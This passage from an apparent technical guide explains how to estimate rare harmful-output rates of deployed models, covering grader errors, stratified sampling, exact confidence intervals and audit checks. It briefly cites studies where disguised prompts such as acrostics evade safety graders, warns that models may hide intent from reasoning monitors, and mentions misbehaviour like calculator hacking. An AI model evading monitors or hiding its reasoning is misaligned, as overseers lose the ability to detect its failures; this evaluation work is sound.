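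Experts only have to read the outputs that the grader flags, because an unflagged output cannot be a false positive. A grader with practically no false positives would flag about 27 of the 300,000 outputs in the sample. If experts confirm all 27, the evaluator gets the same bound from those 27 labels as from labeling the whole sample. If experts had to read all 300,000 outputs, the grader would be nearly pointless, because a random sample of that size contains about 30 real failures, enough to estimate the rate directly with a relative standard error of 18%.

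### Having experts confirm every flag

The same shortcut works for the estimate itself. Experts read every flagged output in the sample, and the evaluator counts only the confirmed failures, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the false-positive rate. In the example, experts read 1,090 outputs and confirm 90, which gives a rate of 0.9 per 10,000. If there are too many flags to read, experts can label a random share of them, with inclusion weights to compensate.

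Expert mistakes now matter more than they would in an ordinary sample, because harmless outputs that the grader wrongly flagged tend to be hard cases. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's false positives are mostly borderline material. If experts wrongly confirmed 5% of the 1,000 false positives as harmful, the count would rise from 90 to 140. A second or third opinion reduces these mistakes. In two policy areas at Pinterest, a majority vote of three human reviewers had false-positive rates 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's.

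Confirmation doesn't find the failures that the grader missed, so it undercounts, just as labelling only flagged log entries does. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity corrects the undercount only if the evaluator knows that sensitivity on live traffic.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a small company study of an agent that takes food and drink orders, shows how bad the undercount can get. The agent's automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. With no flags, experts have no cases to confirm and the Rogan–Gladen formula has no positive rate to correct. The grading model had detected many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the final pass/fail check did not use its quality scores. These were ordering mistakes rather than safety failures, but they show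 why an evaluator should measure the sensitivity of the whole grading system and not just of the model inside it.

### Using the grader only as a score

To count failures that the grader missed, experts must also label some of the outputs it passed. The grader then only affects which outputs the experts see, as the classifier did for stratified sampling and the difference estimator. The estimate is unbiased for the rate the experts would find if they read every output, no matter how many failures the grader misses.

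Suppose experts label all 1,090 flagged answers and a random sample of 8,910 from the other 998,910. Each failure in the sample counts as about 112 failures. The estimate now averages exactly 1 per 10,000, but the sample contains at least one of the 10 missed failures only about one time in 12. Otherwise, the estimate is 0.9 per 10,000, the same as from confirming the flagged answers alone. If the grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, the evaluator can label more of the answers that were nearly flagged, as with the middle stratum in the earlier example.

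The table compares the methods on the million answers, in failures per 10,000. It assumes that the experts make no mistakes and, for the Rogan–Gladen correction, that the sensitivity is known.

| Method | Expert labels | Average estimate | Standard error | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the grader's flags | 0 | 10.9 | 0.33 | All grader mistakes |
| Rogan–Gladen, with a random validation sample | 10,000 | 1.0 | 3.5 | Later changes in the error rates |
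| Experts confirm every flag | 1,090 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Missed failures |
| Experts label all flags and a random sample of the rest | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.35 | Expert mistakes |

Confirmation looks best here only because the grader misses few failures. If the grader's sensitivity fell to 45%, confirmation would average 0.45, with an even smaller standard error. The last method would still average 1.0, but with a larger standard error.

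The last method is also the most sensitive to expert mistakes. If experts wrongly labelled 0.1% of the 8,910 unflagged outputs as harmful, they would add about nine false failures, each counting as 112, and the estimate would return to about 11 per 10,000. Any failure found among unflagged outputs therefore needs an independent second reading before it enters the estimate.

### Why benchmark accuracy may not hold on live traffic

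Real failures are so scarce in a random sample that evaluators often measure sensitivity on a benchmark instead. But sensitivity is an average over kinds of failure. Suppose a grader catches 95% of explicit failures and 45% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 90% on a benchmark where 90% of failures are explicit, but 70% on live traffic where half are explicit.

The way researchers collect a benchmark can make this worse. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested 20 language models as graders on 2,123 real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, and found accuracies from 26% to about 85%. They started with 43,851 conversation snippets from Reddit and kept only those that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe. Harmful conversations that look innocent to most models are therefore missing, which probably inflates the measured sensitivity. The harmless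 conversations that remain were all wrongly flagged by at least four models, so false positives are probably much more common than in ordinary traffic. The human annotator also saw the models' predictions before settling the final labels, which may have biased the labels toward those predictions.

Graders do much worse when the harm is disguised. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven safety graders on 35,508 answers to Chinese prompts that disguised harmful requests, for example by hiding them in acrostics. Several models produced the reference labels, and three experts checked part of them. Four of the graders show the range of results:

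| Grader | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43% | 8% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% |

On the undisguised prompts, most graders disagreed with the reference labels less than 8% of the time in most categories. On the disguised ones, every grader except PolyGuard disagreed 14 to 24% of the time in every category. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem from an audit with 6,442 human-verified samples. Graders that agree closely with people on fixed test sets were, on average, only slightly better than chance at judging adversarial attacks.

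Even the direction of the error varies between graders. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people who could not see the grader's verdicts labelled 500 answers. The grader had flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers and missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, and ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from grading many of the violating answers. An evaluator who drops these ungraded answers, or counts them as passes, will understate the violation rate.

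Unsafe answers are common in these datasets. In the Chinese study, they make up about a fifth of the answers to disguised prompts. The false-positive rates were measured on answers to risky prompts and would probably be far lower on ordinary traffic, but none of the studies shows whether they would fall to 1 in 10,000. Even if the grader had made no mistakes on the 314 safe answers in *SARSteer*, that sample would be too small to establish a rate below about 1%.

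Dobi and colleagues therefore draw validation cases from the same weighted sample as the estimate and apply the same weights to them. This matters most when the grader's errors are concentrated in risky or widely viewed content.

A grader's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions and found that one grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Using one model's validation set to correct both can then reverse the comparison, and in one case the corrected result confidently favoured the less accurate model. For safety graders that read a model's reasoning, Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. The grader's sensitivity would then fall even if the grader stayed the same, and the new model would look safer than it is.

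### Changed graders and false trends

A small change in the grader can look like a change in the model. If the false-positive rate in the running example rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, the apparent rate rises by 18%. With a million answers before the change and a million after, that increase is about four standard errors, so the evaluator would wrongly report that the model had become worse.

Much larger changes are easy to make by accident. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet as the grading model throughout and varied only its instructions. Across 12 versions of the instructions, the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some versions differed in structure or framing, but rewording alone moved the rate by 10.8 percentage points on average across the six models tested. Switching the grading model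 can also change sensitivity. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity was 14 points below a single human reviewer's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above.

Williams and colleagues kept the grading prompts fixed, which helps, but a company that supplies the grading model may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes that the evaluator periodically regrade an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of items with permanent human labels. Because the items don't change, any shift in their scores must come from the grader.

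An anchor set catches large changes in the grader but is usually too small for rare failures. With 1,000 harmless anchors, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12% increases the expected number of false positives from 1 to only 1.2. It is better to also run the new grader on a large stored sample from an earlier month. On the same million answers, the number of flags would rise from about 1,090 to 1,290, and only the change of grader could explain the increase. Experts can then read the answers on which the old and new verdicts differ to find out which grader is right.

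Regrading can't detect a change in traffic that makes the same grader err more often. Suppose all the false positives come from the 1% of conversations that discuss a sensitive subject, where the grader wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. If a news event doubles the share of such conversations, the apparent rate nearly doubles to about 21 per 10,000, even if the model causes no additional harm. Experts who check every flag would detect the problem, because flags per million conversations would rise to about 2,090 while confirmed failures stayed at about 90.

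## Confidence intervals, checks and what to report

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repetitions, but an evaluator normally runs it once. A 95% confidence interval allows for the error in that single estimate. If the evaluator repeated the study many times, at least 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that do is called the coverage. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, but its coverage can be far below 95% when failures are rare.

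The evaluator calculates the standard error from the same failures as the estimate, so if the heavily weighted failures are missing from the sample, both are too low. This happened in about 99% of runs in the earlier example of a proposal that missed a kind of failure. Nearly all of those intervals exclude the true rate, so the coverage is about 1% even though the estimator is unbiased.

Tests on real simulation problems show milder versions of this. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* reports coverage below 95% for several nominal 95% intervals, as low as 86% in one case, and about 99% for deliberately loose intervals. *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling* (2010) found that uncorrected importance sampling intervals can have much lower coverage than stated. Its corrected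 intervals had at least the stated coverage without being excessively long.

### Exact intervals for plain counts

For plain counting, the Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the problem. Suppose the evaluator finds K failures in n independent outputs. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which K or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which K or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, or zero if K is zero.

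The table compares it with the usual interval when failures are rare. The figures are expected failure counts in a sample of the same size, so dividing them by n gives rates.

| Failures found | Usual 95% interval | Clopper–Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 19.3 to 40.7 | 20.2 to 42.8 |
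| 100 | 80.4 to 119.6 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

The two intervals are almost the same at 100 failures but very different below 10. When a sample is expected to contain three failures, the usual interval covers the true rate only about 80% of the time, mostly because it falls entirely below the true rate whenever the evaluator finds zero failures or one.

Bai and Lam (2023) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* that the Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for any sample size and rate. Its coverage is usually above 95% because counts are whole numbers. They also examine Wilson's interval, a popular alternative that often performs well but has no such guarantee. For example, if the expected number of failures is 0.17, the evaluator finds at least one about 16% of the time. When that happens, Wilson's interval starts above the true rate, so its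 coverage is about 84%.

For a plain count, there is little reason to use anything other than the exact interval, since it takes no more work. A common rule of thumb is to trust the usual interval once the sample contains about 30 failures. Bai and Lam point out that this is circular, because inferring from 30 observed failures that the expected number is also about 30 already relies on the approximation the rule is meant to justify.

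### When the sample contains no failures

When no failures are observed, the usual confidence interval runs from zero to zero. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample also contains only zeros. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero events do not establish zero risk.

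If the failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. This is a one-sided 95% bound, so it is lower than the 3.7 in the table. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 outputs in a row without a failure.

Small samples give wide confidence intervals, even when no failures are observed. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often models gave catastrophic answers in simulated attack conversations, using 50 conversations per test. For Amazon's Nova Premier, the median interval in two sets of cybercrime tests was 0 to 7.1%, which is the Clopper–Pearson interval for no failures in 50. A model with that result could still fail in one attack conversation in 15.

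*SignalCount* (2026), a service that estimates how many records in a collection match a description, sensibly reports "fewer than" an upper limit when none of the n sampled records match. The limit is the 90% bound, 2.3/n, but is never set below 1%, which would be too high to be useful for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The same bound is loose for the stratified sample from the 10-million-conversation log. The stratum with the lowest scores contained 9.78 million conversations, and the evaluator labelled 4,513 of them. If none of these is a failure, the 95% upper bound on the stratum's failure rate is 3/4,513, or about 1 in 1,500. At that rate, the stratum would contain about 6,500 failures, but the whole log contains only 1,000.

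To bound the number of failures in the whole log, the evaluator can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the three strata and add up their upper bounds. Suppose the labels include 120 failures in the flagged stratum, one in the middle stratum and none in the lowest. The estimate is then 968 failures, with an estimated standard error of about 100. The upper bound is about 10,400, and about 8,900 of that comes from the lowest stratum.

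The labels don't prove that the lowest stratum is nearly free of failures, though the evaluator may have other good reasons to think so. A small estimated standard error therefore doesn't establish an upper bound on the number of failures. Lowering the upper limit on failures in this stratum from 6,500 to 1,000 would take about 29,000 labels with no failures among them, and lowering it to 100 would take about 290,000. An evaluator who mainly needs a guarantee should give this stratum many more labels than Neyman allocation does.

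### Failures from the same user

All these intervals assume independent outputs. When one user causes several failures, the sample contains less information than its size suggests. The design effect is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula from survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + ρ(average number of turns per user − 1)

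Here ρ is the correlation between turns from the same user. In the first section's example, 10,000 users wrote 200,000 turns, and 5 of those users accounted for the 20 failures. If each of the five had four failures, ρ is about 0.16 and the design effect is 4, so the 200,000 turns give about as much information as 50,000 independent turns.

When failures are rare, the design effect can be estimated by summing the squares of each user's failure count and dividing by the total number of failures. For five users with four failures each, this gives 5 × 16 ÷ 20 = 4. If one user had 16 failures and the other four had one each, the design effect would be 13, and the relative standard error would rise from 45% to 81%.

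Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which makes the same correction directly from the scores:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × sum of (s − s̄)(s′ − s̄) over all pairs of different turns from the same user

Here s and s′ are the scores of the two turns in a pair, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When the failures come in groups of four, the ordinary term contributes 20/n² and the pairs contribute 60/n², so the variance is again four times as large.

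An evaluator can also resample by user:

1. Draw 10,000 users at random with replacement, keeping all of each user's turns together.
2. Calculate the failure rate in the resulting set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

With four failures each, this gives an interval of about 0.2 to 2.0 per 10,000 turns. Treating the turns as independent gives 0.6 to 1.5, which is much too narrow.

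Both corrections need enough users. *GYROval* cites advice that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. The log has 10,000 users, but only five had a failure, and those five determine the variance. It is safer to calculate the exact interval for five failing users and multiply it by four failures per user, which gives 0.3 to 2.3 per 10,000. This method still treats the number of failures per user as known.

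### Effective sample size under unequal weights

Unequal weights also reduce precision. Kish's effective sample size is a common measure of the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all weights are equal and falls when a few weights dominate. But it is calculated from the weights of all labelled entries, nearly all of which are harmless, so it can be badly wrong for rare failures. It does not account for the benefit of giving small weights to the entries most likely to fail. The 10,000 labels in the stratified example have an effective sample size of about 4,700. A simple random sample of that size would have a relative standard error of about 146%, while the stratified estimate's actual relative standard error is about 15%.

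In the simulation by Dobi and colleagues, an exponent of 2 gave the narrowest interval but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the number of labels. They treat the number of violations in the sample as the more important limit for policies that are rarely violated.

A more useful version applies Kish's formula only to the failures, which gives roughly the number of equally weighted failures that would provide the same precision. With 120 failures of weight 7.5 and one of weight 71, the result is about 80. Adding one failure from the lowest stratum, with a weight of 2,167, would reduce the result to about two. No version of the formula can show whether the sample missed a heavily weighted failure.

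### Comparing two periods or two models

The best way to judge a difference is to calculate an interval for the difference or ratio, because separate intervals can overlap even when there is evidence of a change. For example, if an old model fails 30 times and a new one 15 times in samples of equal size, the separate exact intervals are 20.2 to 42.8 and 8.4 to 24.7, which overlap despite evidence of a change.

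The two models can be compared directly using the new model's share of their 45 total failures. If their failure rates were equal, the expected share would be 50%. The new model produced 15 of the 45, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 20% to 49% for its share. This corresponds to a failure rate between 25% and 96% of the old model's, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement but weak evidence about its size.

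Running both models on the same prompts removes some of the noise caused by which prompts happened to arrive. If the models are closely related, it can also reduce the amount of grading. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, note that when two models give the same answer to a prompt, its grade cancels in the difference, so the evaluator can skip grading it. In tests on small updates to two small models, their method avoided 56% and 90% of the gradings still needed after reusing grades for repeated answers. The evaluator must still count the ungraded prompts in the sample size, and will lack their grades if someone later wants each model's own rate.

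To compare two periods, Dobi and colleagues use weekly averages. If days are independent, the smallest relative change they can detect with 80% power is about 0.76 times the half-width of a daily confidence interval, expressed as a fraction of the rate. If the daily interval is ±20% of the rate, for example, they can detect a change of about 15%. However, days are often correlated. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of days in a week would multiply the variance of the weekly average by 2.8 and raise the smallest detectable change to about 25%. Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

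Even a statistically clear change between periods may not come from the model, because rates varied a lot within single deployments in Williams and colleagues' data. A before-and-after comparison needs several earlier weeks of data, or the evaluator may mistake ordinary fluctuation for the effect of an update.

The smoothed estimate from the first section, (K + ½)/(n + 1), is known as Jeffreys smoothing. It keeps ratios finite when a count is zero but can make them misleading. With no failures, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000 for a sample of 200,000 answers and 0.07 per 100,000 for a sample of 700,000. The ratio between these rates is 3.5 only because the samples differ in size.

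This affected Williams and colleagues' adversarial-prompt baseline. Because its extremism prompts never produced a failure, the smoothed rates contained no information about how the earlier models differed. The line fitted through them forecast 0.1 failures per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 4.6. The smoothed value after a zero count is also only about a sixth of the 3/n bound. A report that uses smoothing should give the raw counts alongside the smoothed rates.

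### Stopping early and choosing afterwards

Checking results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they meet the limit makes a wrong approval more likely. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and an evaluator plans to approve the model as soon as the one-sided 95% upper bound falls below that limit. A single test at a fixed sample size would wrongly approve the model 5% of the time. If the evaluator checks after every output, they can first approve it at about 30,000 outputs if there have been no failures, then at about 47,000 if there has been one, and so on. By 105,000 outputs, the chance of a wrong approval is about 13%.

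Approving only after an unbroken run of clean outputs doesn't cause this problem. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) studies such a rule and finds that a system whose true rate is twice the limit passes only about 0.25% of the time. The error grows when the evaluator continues after a failure and keeps looking for another chance to approve. One remedy is to plan a fixed number of checks and divide the allowed error probability among them. With five checks, each would use a 99% bound, which is 4.6/n after zero failures, compared with 3/n for a 95% bound.

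Some bounds remain valid no matter when sampling stops. *CITE* (2026), a method for deciding when a model's most frequent answer is reliable, includes one for categories that have not appeared yet. This bound covers all possible unseen categories at once, so it is much looser than the rule of three, which covers one category chosen in advance. After 100,000 draws, the rule of three gives a limit of 3 per 100,000. The *CITE* bound gives about 13 per 100,000 with an overall error of 5%, a third of which the method reserves for this bound.

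Stopping after a set number of failures is also valid, but it needs different formulas. If an evaluator stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of outputs, the estimate averages about nine times the true rate when that rate is 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator stops at the tenth failure, ten divided by the number of outputs still overstates the rate by about 11% on average. Dividing nine by one less than the number of outputs removes the bias. Bai and Lam give the matching exact interval. For a tenth failure at output 100,000, it runs from 4.8 to 17.1 per 100,000, slightly narrower than the interval for a fixed sample size.

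Choosing an estimator after seeing the results causes a similar bias. Suppose an evaluator has two independent unbiased estimates, each with a relative standard error of 30%, and reports the lower one. The reported rate is then about 17% too low on average, or about 35% too low if the evaluator reports the lowest of five such estimates. Each choice may seem reasonable, since there is usually a technical argument for preferring one method to another.

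Williams and colleagues show how much later changes can affect results. Besides the error in the adversarial baseline mentioned earlier, they found after seeing the outcomes that a production rate had been mistyped as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting both errors raised the p-value for their method beating the previous model's rates from 0.20 to 0.66, and for beating adversarial prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. Both corrections made the method look worse. The paper reports the results from every stage, so readers can see the effect of each revision.

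### A preregistered threshold for unknown failures

The bounds so far apply to a failure that the evaluator is already tracking. Williams and colleagues also wanted to test whether GPT-5.4 had any new kind of misalignment. They predicted that no new kind would occur at or above a threshold, which came out at about 2.86 per 100,000 answers. The calculation has three steps:

1. Assume that the audit will find any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample.
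2. Allow for up to 10 new kinds and a total error of 5%, which leaves 0.5% for each.
3. Find the rate at which a behaviour would appear fewer than 10 times only 0.5% of the time.

The third step requires an expected count of 20, which is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 in the sample of about 700,000 conversations. This threshold is almost seven times the limit of 0.43 per 100,000 for a tracked failure that never appeared in the same sample. The audit found nothing new, consistent with the prediction, but a behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 28 times in every million answers.

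The weak point is the assumption that the audit has perfect recall, meaning that it never misses a kind of misbehaviour with at least 10 examples. If it overlooked one such kind in five, the error for a single kind would be at least 20%, however large the sample. The evidence for recall comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before the release of GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because the behaviour was relatively common. A subtle failure with 10 examples in 700,000 conversations would be much harder to find.

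### Checking the whole procedure

An evaluator can test recall directly by adding known failures to a copy of the log before the classifier scores it. The evaluator does not tell the labellers which entries were planted, and leaves those entries out of the final estimate. If an audit finds all 59 independent planted failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the audit would find at least 95% of failures like them.

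In a stratified design, the evaluator can also see which stratum each planted failure lands in without any labelling. Suppose 300 are planted and none lands in the lowest stratum. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of such failures fall there. If the other strata contain about 970 failures, the limit for the lowest stratum is about 10 instead of 6,500. But the lower limit depends entirely on the planted failures resembling the real ones. If they are all obvious requests for weapons, they provide little evidence about failures that the classifier has never encountered, so both limits belong in the report.

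As a second check, the evaluator can run the sampling procedure on a behaviour that a simple rule can count exactly across the whole log, such as the use of a particular phrase, while treating its rate as unknown. Since the rule supplies the labels, the evaluator can repeat the selection 1,000 times and count how many of the 95% intervals contain the true rate. If the procedure is correct, at least about 935 should. The behaviour should be rare and hard for the classifier to predict, because a procedure can pass on a common one and still fail on the real target.

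An evaluator can check a method that generates new answers by comparing its estimate with brute-force counting on a more common version of the failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) for a splitting method that estimates how often prompts from an artificial distribution trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. They ran it five times in each of four settings and compared the results with Clopper–Pearson intervals from direct sampling. The average of the five runs fell inside the interval in all four settings, as did most of the individual runs.

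Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that they checked this way. They are right to do so, because a method can work at 1 in 100 and miss an entire kind of failure at 1 in 1,000,000. The spread between runs also matters more than their average, because an evaluator will usually have only one run.

### What a published rate needs

The following example fills in the details for the stratified log. The results of the checks are invented.

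| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure | Usable instructions for making a weapon, under version 3 of the grading guide |
| Model and traffic | One model version and system prompt, 1 to 31 August; consumer chat, excluding temporary chats and conversations with attachments |
| Unit and rate | Conversations; realised rate for this log of 10 million |
| Selection | Three strata by classifier score, with random selection inside each |
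| Labels and failures | Flagged: 120 failures in 2,675 labels; middle: 1 in 2,812; rest: 0 in 4,513 |
| Grader | Two experts, with a third where they disagreed; no correction for remaining mistakes |
| Estimate | 0.97 per 10,000, with an estimated standard error of 0.10 |
| 95% upper bound | 10.4 per 10,000, mostly from the lowest stratum |
| Dependence | The 121 failures came from 104 users; no effect on the realised rate |
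| Plan | Thresholds, number of labels and estimator all fixed before labelling |
| Checks | 300 planted failures: 268 flagged, 32 in the middle, none in the rest; upper bound held in 996 of 1,000 trials with a known phrase |

A one-sentence summary should include both the estimate and the bound, such as "We estimate about one failure per 10,000 conversations, but we cannot rule out a rate of ten per 10,000 from our labels alone." Without the bound, the result would look far more certain than it is. To forecast next month's rate, an evaluator would also need to account for chance variation in traffic, including the dependence between conversations from the same user.

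The evaluator should also keep the files used to produce the table. For each daily run, Dobi and colleagues store the sampled items with their weights, the grader's outputs, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy that produced them. An auditor can then recalculate any published figure, or regrade the same sample when someone doubts a change in the rate.
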